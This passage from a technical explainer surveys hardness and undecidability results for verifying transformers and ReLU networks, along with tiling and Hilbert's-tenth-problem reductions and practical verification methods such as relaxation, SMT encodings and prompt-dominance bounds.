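The hardness proofs use a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. It has finitely many internal states and moves one cell at a time. For every such machine, Bournez and colleagues constructed a network that simulates the machine when the network is run in a loop. The network keeps four numbers. One stores the tape to the left of the machine's current cell, another stores the machine's state and the rest of the tape, the third holds intermediate calculations, and the fourth records errors.

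As in their NP-completeness proof for networks with four nodes per layer, the tape's symbols are the base-4 digits 1 and 3. A permitted region of starting states again contains numbers with other digits. A finite ReLU network cannot check infinitely many digits in advance, so this one checks each digit just before the machine reads it. If $x$ is the stored number and $z=4x$, the check is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(3-z-\mathrm{ReLU}\big(5-2z-\mathrm{ReLU}(2-z+\mathrm{ReLU}(1-z))\big)\Big).$$

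This is 0 when $z$ lies between 1 and 2 or between 3 and 4, that is, when the first digit can be read as 1 or 3. For $x=0.6$, whose first base-4 digit is 2, $z$ is 2.4 and the result is 0.4. The fourth number stores the largest error so far, so it never returns to 0 after an invalid digit. The forbidden region consists of states in which the machine has finished and the recorded error is 0, so invalid starting states cannot cause a false yes.

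Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable even if only one starting state is permitted. There is then no input to search for, and each step is quick to calculate, but no algorithm can always tell whether the machine will ever finish. This is the halting problem, which applies to ordinary software and to networks run in a loop, but not to a single pass through a network.

Real control systems may not behave like these networks. Reading a tape multiplies a number by 4 at every step, so an error of size $\delta$ grows to about $4^k\delta$ after $k$ steps, whereas engineers usually want small disturbances to die out. Bournez and colleagues believe, but have not proved, that reachability within a limited number of steps is easier for networks that never move two states further apart.

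## What has been proved about transformers themselves?

Verifying a transformer is NP-hard because of the feedforward networks inside it. The reductions that prove this use a fixed number of token positions. But a transformer can also accept inputs of any length, which can make verification much harder and sometimes impossible.

### Is there an input that the model accepts?

In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer and colleagues treat a transformer encoder as a classifier of words, meaning finite sequences of tokens. The encoder reads the whole word, calculates a number at the last position, and accepts the word if this number is 1. The satisfiability problem is:

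*Given an encoder $T$, is there a non-empty word $w$ with $T(w)=1$?*

As with REACH, one verifies a requirement by searching for a violation. For example, if a model should accept a message only when every key is immediately followed by a value, one checks whether the model accepts any message that breaks this rule.

The unknown in REACH is a vector with a fixed number of real coordinates. In the satisfiability problem, it is a word, which is a list of tokens from a finite alphabet and can have any length. There are finitely many words of each length, so the search is infinite only because the length is unlimited. A program that tries shorter words first will eventually find a word the model accepts if there is one. Otherwise it will run forever, unless we know a length beyond which there is no need to look. Whether such a length exists, and how large it is, depends on details of the attention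 mechanism and the arithmetic.

### Tilings and undecidability

Sälzer and colleagues proved that no algorithm solves the satisfiability problem for a class of encoders that theorists often study. These encoders have three features:

- The vector for the token at position $i$ contains the numbers $i$ and $0+1+\dots+i$.
- A small ReLU network may process the dot product of a query and a key to produce the attention score.
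- Attention uses hardmax, which divides all the weight equally among the positions with the highest score. Softmax gives every position some weight.

The proof uses a tiling problem. Given a finite set of tile types and rules about which tiles may stand next to or above each other, we have to fill a triangle whose rows contain one tile, two tiles, three tiles and so on, starting with a given tile and ending with another. The triangle may have any number of rows. No algorithm decides whether this is possible for every set of tiles, because tilings can imitate a computer. Each row describes the computer's memory at one moment, and the rules for vertical neighbours make the next row describe the following moment. A complete tiling then exists only if the computer eventually stops, so deciding whether one exists would mean solving the halting problem.

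To turn a tiling into a word, we write its rows one after another. The encoder has to accept exactly the words that describe correct tilings. With rows, columns and positions numbered from 0, a triangle with three rows looks like this:

| Position in the word | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Column | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Position of the tile to the right | – | 2 | – | 4 | 5 | – |
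| Position of the tile below | 1 | 3 | 4 | – | – | – |

The tile below a tile in row $r$ is always $r+1$ positions further on. The encoder checks the tiling in four layers:

1. Two layers work out the row and column of every position. The sums in the position vectors help here, because rows start at positions 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on.
2. In the third layer, one attention head looks at the previous position, one at the next position and one at the tile below. Feedforward networks then check the rules.
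3. The fourth layer brings the results of all these checks to the last position.

Attention lets a transformer compare tiles that are far apart. Suppose the transformer has computed, at one position, the index $f$ of the tile to compare with. The score $-|f-j|$ for position $j$ is highest at $j=f$. A dot product can compute $f-j$, and two ReLU nodes turn this into $-|f-j|$. For the tile at position 2, $f$ is 4, and the scores of the six positions are −4, −3, −2, −1, 0 and −1. Hardmax gives all the weight to position 4, so the head copies only that tile. Softmax would give position 4 only about 52% of the weight and mix in the other tiles.

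A feedforward network with a fixed number of inputs can check triangles only up to a fixed size. But the encoder applies the same weights at every position, so a single encoder can check triangles of any size.

The problem is still undecidable for log-precision encoders, in which the number of bits grows in proportion to the logarithm of the word's length. That is enough precision for the proof because its largest numbers grow only polynomially with the length. For a word of a million tokens, the largest sum in the position vectors is about $5\times10^{11}$, which takes 39 bits.

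### Softmax and Hilbert's tenth problem

Sälzer and colleagues left open whether the problem is also undecidable for softmax attention, which real transformers use. In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) proved that it is, even for encoders with two attention layers and no positional information. Such encoders can only use how often each token occurs.

The proof relies on Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for an algorithm that decides whether a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. Matiyasevich, Robinson, Davis and Putnam showed that no such algorithm exists. Applying this result requires an encoder that accepts a word exactly when its token counts solve a given equation.

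With zero queries and keys, hardmax computes a plain average, just as softmax does. Such averages are enough to multiply numbers. For example, in the equation $x^2-2y^2=1$, $x$ is the number of a's in the word and $y$ is the number of b's. The solution $x=3$, $y=2$ gives the word aaabb, and the encoder adds an end marker, so there are six positions.

- The first attention layer calculates the share of each token: ½ for a, ⅓ for b and ⅙ for the end marker.
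- A feedforward block writes ½ at every a and 0 elsewhere, using $\mathrm{ReLU}(½-(1-u))$, where $u$ is 1 at an a and 0 at other tokens. It does the same for b with ⅓ and for the end marker with ⅙.
- The second attention layer averages these numbers. The results are $\frac{9}{36}$, $\frac{4}{36}$ and $\frac{1}{36}$, which are $x^2$, $y^2$ and 1, each divided by 36.

The encoder then computes $\frac{9}{36}-2\cdot\frac{4}{36}-\frac{1}{36}=0$, so the word encodes a solution. For any word with six positions, including the end marker, this number is a multiple of $\frac1{36}$. Subtracting its absolute value from $\frac1{36}$ therefore gives a positive result only if the equation holds. Two layers are enough for every polynomial equation, because adding unknowns breaks it up into quadratic equations.

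The method also works at log precision. It needs neither sharp attention nor an elaborate position encoding, so restricting these features would not make the problem decidable.

Models that write text before answering are no easier to check. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) shows that such models, using softmax attention, can simulate any computer program if there is no limit on how much they write. Therefore, even for a single fixed prompt, no algorithm can always tell whether a model will eventually write a forbidden token.

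### Limiting the length of the input

Real models have a maximum input length, and with such a limit the satisfiability problem is always decidable. Its complexity depends on how the instance specifies the limit. For encoders that can perform the tiling check, Sälzer and colleagues proved that the problem is

- NP-complete if the limit is in unary, with one symbol per token,
- NEXPTIME-complete if the limit is in binary.

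The witness is an accepted word, which we check by running the encoder. This takes time polynomial in the length of the word and the size of the encoder. If the limit on word length is written in binary, however, the word can be exponentially longer than the instance. This binary version is NEXPTIME-hard, and NEXPTIME is known to be larger than NP, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm even if P = NP. The hardness proofs use the tiling problem for triangles of limited size.

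With the unary limit, the problem is therefore in the same complexity class as REACH, and the lower bound from the feedforward blocks is the best possible. The unary version is also more realistic, since anyone who runs the model has to process the whole input.

Attention alone can make the problem this hard. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) studies whether some prompt makes a model reveal protected text. It shows that proving no permitted prompt leads to the forbidden output is coNP-complete, even for transformers with two attention layers, one head per layer and no feedforward blocks. The proof uses MAX-CUT, the problem of dividing the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. The prompt's free tokens assign the nodes to groups, the first attention layer collects information about each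 edge, and the second adds it up. The two possible outcomes differ by a margin that shrinks only polynomially, so the difficulty does not depend on extremely small differences.

A single attention head can be easy to analyse. Suppose position $i$ has attention weight $b_i>0$ before normalisation and value $v_i$, and the output is forbidden if the weighted average exceeds a threshold $\theta$. Because the sum of the weights is positive,

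$$\frac{\sum_i b_iv_i}{\sum_i b_i}>\theta\quad\text{exactly when}\quad\sum_i b_i(v_i-\theta)>0.$$

If the query is fixed and each $b_i$ and $v_i$ depends only on the token at position $i$, we can choose the worst token for each position separately. With a thousand free positions, this takes a thousand small searches instead of a search over every combination of tokens.

This method fails if the model adds the results of two heads, because the sum has two different denominators. Feng and Stiller show that verification is then coNP-complete, using the problem of dividing a list of numbers into two groups with the same total. For the list 3, 5, 8, for example, each of three tokens assigns one number to head 1 or head 2. In each head, a token's weight is 1, plus its number if assigned to that head, and its value is 0. A fourth token has weight 1 and value −1 in both heads. The heads then output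 $-1/B_1$ and $-1/B_2$, where each $B$ is 4 plus the total assigned to that head. Since $B_1+B_2$ is always 24, the sum of the outputs is largest when $B_1=B_2=12$, where it is $-\frac16$. The model can reach $-\frac16$ only because 3 + 5 = 8. With long numbers, a nearly equal division gives almost the same output, so this construction depends on tiny differences.

The easy case extends to models whose earlier layers let each position depend on at most $R$ neighbouring tokens, and in which one head then averages over the whole prompt. For these models, Feng and Stiller's algorithm runs in time $|\Sigma|^{O(R)}$ multiplied by a polynomial factor, where $|\Sigma|$ is the size of the vocabulary. For a fixed vocabulary, the running time is polynomial as long as $R$ grows no faster than the logarithm of the prompt's length. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, three neighbouring tokens already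 have about $10^{14}$ combinations. They also argue that the exponential dependence on $R$ is unavoidable, but their argument assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Anthropic's 3SAT algorithm refuted in October 2026.

Feng and Stiller also prove a result about a single fixed model. A fixed language model, unlike a fixed feedforward network, can receive ever longer prompts, so complexity theory applies to it. They describe a text-generating transformer that reads a logical formula, followed by an assignment, and then checks the assignment step by step as it writes, using the same weights for every formula. If we fix the formula in the prompt and leave the assignment free, deciding whether the model never writes the forbidden token is coNP-complete.

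If the model chooses its tokens at random, a developer might want to prove that every prompt has at most a 1% chance of producing a forbidden output. This can be harder, because checking even one prompt exactly may require counting the random choices that lead to such an output. But if the only random choice is a single draw from a probability table that the model computes, it is enough to add up the probabilities of the forbidden outputs, and the problem is back in coNP.

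### Finite-width arithmetic without a length limit

Rounded arithmetic can make the problem decidable even if words may have any length. Sälzer and colleagues proved that the problem is in NEXPTIME for encoders that use softmax or hardmax, compute in finite-width arithmetic, and have a periodic position encoding, which repeats after a fixed number $p$ of positions. They define the encoder's size as a sum of several quantities, including $p$ and the number of bits.

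The proof shows that if such an encoder accepts any word, it accepts one of at most exponential length. These encoders have no masking, so each position attends to the whole word. Two positions with the same token start with the same vector if the distance between them is a multiple of $p$. Attention therefore depends on the word only through how often each combination of token and position vector occurs. A fixed number of bits is not enough to distinguish all large counts. In a plain average over $n$ positions, for example, the weight $1/n$ eventually rounds to 0. If a word is long enough, one can cut out a stretch whose length is a multiple of $p$ without changing the result. Repeating this gives an accepted word of at most exponential length, which serves as the witness.

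Sälzer and colleagues proved a NEXPTIME lower bound only for encoders with arbitrary position encodings. The tiling proof needs an encoder that rejects words above a certain length. An encoder with a periodic encoding can do this only if the period is about as long as the longest permitted word, which makes the encoder exponentially large. An arbitrary encoding can contain the position number. In finite-width arithmetic, this number either stops at the largest value the format can store or starts again. The problem therefore remains decidable, but the shortest accepted word could be much longer. With $b$ bits, the encoding can have a period of up to $2^b$, and the proof for periodic encodings then allows words of doubly exponential length.

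### Doubly exponential counters

For another kind of transformer, accepted words can really be that long. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study unique-hard attention, where each position attends only to the position with the highest score. A fixed rule breaks ties by picking the leftmost or the rightmost. The model has no position encoding, but it can use masking to let a position attend only to earlier or only to later positions.

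They proved that deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one word is EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory, and it contains NEXPTIME. Deciding whether two of these transformers accept the same words is also EXPSPACE-complete.

The lower bound comes from transformers that count. One of the paper's examples is a transformer that accepts only words of the form

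$$0000\,a_1\#\,0001\,a_2\#\,0010\,a_3\#\cdots\#\,1111\,a_{16}\#,$$

where each $a_i$ is one of three letters and certain letters may not follow each other. Each # attends to the most recent earlier # and checks that the four-digit number has gone up by one. The word has 96 symbols. With $N$ digits in place of four, the transformer is only polynomially larger, but the word has $(N+2)\,2^N$ symbols, or about 23 million for $N=20$.

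We can then treat such a word as a row of a table with $2^N$ columns, and write many rows one after another. The $N$-digit numbers now label the columns. To compare a cell with the one in the same column of the previous row, the transformer attends to the most recent cell with the same label. If we store the digits of a label as 1 and −1, the dot product of two labels is $N$ if they agree and at most $N-2$ if they don't. The cells with the same label therefore tie for the highest attention score, and the rule for ties picks the most recent one.

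The table gives the transformer a tiling problem with rows of exponential width. These rows can simulate a computer that counts in binary with $2^N$ digits, which takes at least $2^{2^N}$ steps and one row per step. The tiling therefore needs at least 65,536 rows for $N=4$ and more than $10^{308}$ for $N=10$. At $N=10$ the transformer is still small, but every input it accepts is too long to use in a test.

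Attention can let these same transformers describe a set of words compactly. To accept the same words, a finite automaton would have to be doubly exponentially larger, and a recurrent neural network in finite-width arithmetic would have to be exponentially larger. Compact models tend to be harder to verify because the verifier has to unfold more of their structure.

For the upper bound, Bergsträßer and colleagues translate the transformer into a formula of linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "every b comes directly after an a". Each position in the transformer copies the vector of only one other position, so there is no averaging and the numbers in the calculation stay short. The formula is therefore at most exponentially longer than the transformer. Deciding whether such a formula can be true takes memory polynomial in the formula's length, and so exponential in the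 transformer's size.

### Why the two bounds do not conflict

The NEXPTIME bound and the EXPSPACE-completeness result apply to different models. If they applied to the same model, the two classes would be equal. Precision doesn't explain the difference, because Bergsträßer and colleagues' lower bound needs only whole numbers of a fixed size.

The difference is how much information a position has about the order of the tokens. In Sälzer and colleagues' periodic encoders, attention cannot distinguish two tokens that are $p$ positions apart, and no mask shows which comes first, so removing part of the word may have no effect. With masking and the rightmost rule for ties, a position can find the most recent cell of a column, however long the word is. Removing some of the rows would put the wrong rows next to each other, which the transformer would detect.

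A small change to the attention rule makes the problem easier. If every layer attends only to earlier positions and breaks ties by choosing the leftmost, the problem is in NEXPTIME. Attention can then find the first cell of a column but not the previous cell in that column, so it cannot compare each row with the row before it.

### What is known about rounded softmax

Transformers with unique-hard attention, a simplified version of softmax, can recognise every set of words that fixed-precision softmax transformers can, but perhaps with a much smaller model. The EXPSPACE lower bound therefore does not automatically apply to softmax transformers, and Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how compact these can be.

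Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) show in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that the answer depends on where the model rounds. They wanted to find out how long training examples must be to guarantee that a model handles longer ones correctly. This problem is closely related to verification because both require a limit on the length of the shortest word that reveals a difference.

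If the model rounds to a fixed number of bits everywhere except inside attention, the satisfiability problem is undecidable, even with two layers. The proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem again, but the model now only has to compare counts. To express $2\times3=6$, one can use the word

$$xx\;zzyZZY\;zzyZZY\;zzyZZY.$$

It contains two x's, three y's and six z's. At every y, the model checks that the number of z's so far minus the number of Z's so far equals the number of x's. At every Y, it checks that the numbers of z's and Z's so far are equal. Each block must therefore contain as many z's as there are x's, so the total number of z's is the number of x's times the number of blocks.

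If the model also rounds inside attention, it can count only up to a limit. Yang and colleagues proved that the shortest accepted word then has at most exponential length. It can be that long, because one layer with $p$ bits can reject every word with fewer than $2^p$ a's, or 65,536 for 16 bits. They do not name a complexity class, but their bound puts the problem in NEXPTIME, because one can guess a word of at most exponential length and run the model on it.

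The problem is also NP-hard. Yang and colleagues show how to combine conditions such as "token $i$ occurs at least once" using "and", "or" and "not", and translate the result into such a model of polynomial size. Replacing each variable $X_i$ of a 3SAT formula with the condition for token $i$ gives a model that accepts some word exactly when the formula is satisfiable. This leaves a large gap between the NP lower bound and the NEXPTIME upper bound.

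| Transformer | Input length | Complexity of satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| Hardmax, positions and their sums in the vectors, exact or log precision | any | undecidable |
| The same | limit in unary | NP-complete |
| The same | limit in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Softmax with two layers and no positions, exact or log precision | any | undecidable |
| Softmax, fixed precision except inside attention | any | undecidable |
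| Softmax, fixed precision also inside attention | any | NP-hard, in NEXPTIME |
| Softmax or hardmax in finite-width arithmetic, periodic positions | any | in NEXPTIME |
| Finite-width arithmetic, arbitrary positions | any | decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Unique-hard attention with masking | any | EXPSPACE-complete |

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) lists as an open question whether some natural class of models between the two kinds of rounding has manageable bounds on the length of training examples.

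### What verifiers can do

Bergsträßer and colleagues describe practical verification of transformers as largely out of reach, in contrast to the progress on feedforward networks. Bollig wrote in 2026 that only a few works address it. Sälzer and colleagues list methods published between 2019 and 2021. These methods are all incomplete, so the hardness theorems do not rule them out.

**Relaxation.** These verifiers usually replace each step with bounds that are easier to calculate, as CROWN does for ReLU nodes. They typically check whether small changes to the token vectors, or replacing a few words, can change the model's answer. Attention is harder to bound than a ReLU node because it multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the input.

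Suppose a position attends to two others, each with a weight between 0.45 and 0.55, and both have the same unknown value between 0.9 and 1.1. The weights add up to 1, so the true output is also between 0.9 and 1.1. If a verifier bounds the two products separately and adds the results, it gets a range from 0.81 to 1.21, which is twice as wide. A verifier that keeps track of the weights adding up to 1 avoids this error, but other errors remain and can grow from layer to layer.

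**Complete encodings.** A complete verifier could translate a small transformer with a fixed input length into a formula for an SMT solver, a program that looks for solutions to formulas combining logic and arithmetic. Reluplex is such a solver for ReLU networks. With unique-hard attention, each position attends to exactly one position, and the formula has to describe which one. For ten positions, a single head has $10^{10}$ possible attention patterns. Each feedforward block also runs once per position, so a block with 100 ReLU nodes contributes 1,000 nodes whose state may be undecided.

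Softmax introduces exponentials and products of unknown quantities. In exact arithmetic, these raise the same difficulties as verifying sigmoid networks. In finite-width arithmetic, the solver can work with individual bits, but the formula must then encode every multiplication bit by bit. In both cases, complete encodings are practical only for very small models.

**Replacing the transformer by an automaton.** *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) approximates a transformer with one attention layer by a weighted automaton, a finite automaton whose transitions carry numbers. The paper first rewrites attention as a running average that the model updates after each token. This construction assumes that the final token's query is known from the start. With a finite vocabulary, keeping a separate average for each possible final token can remove this assumption.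 The paper then fits an automaton to the model's outputs on all strings up to a certain length.

For larger models that one can only sample from, a proposed statistical test checks whether the model's outputs are close to those of some automaton. A positive result holds with a chosen level of confidence but is not a proof about every input, so a rare forbidden output could still occur.

**Prompts that outweigh added text.** A proof can be much easier if most of the input is fixed. Suppose a prompt of 10,000 known tokens comes first, followed by up to ten unknown tokens and a fixed end marker where we read the output. Consider a single softmax head whose scores always lie between $-B$ and $B$. With $n$ known and $m$ unknown tokens, the unknown ones together receive at most the weight

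$$\frac{m\,e^{B}}{m\,e^{B}+n\,e^{-B}}.$$

For $B=1$, this is about 0.0073. If all values lie between −1 and 1, the unknown tokens can shift the head's output by at most 0.015. We can therefore run the model once without them, and if the output is more than 0.015 from the threshold for a different answer, no choice of the ten tokens can change the answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this single run covers about $10^{47}$ possible added texts.

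With masking, the idea extends to deeper models, because the prompt's tokens don't attend to the text that follows, so that text can't change their vectors in any layer. The verifier only has to bound what happens at the unknown tokens and the end marker. But the proof requires small attention scores. For $B=5$, the ten unknown tokens could receive up to 96% of the attention weight, which makes the bound useless.
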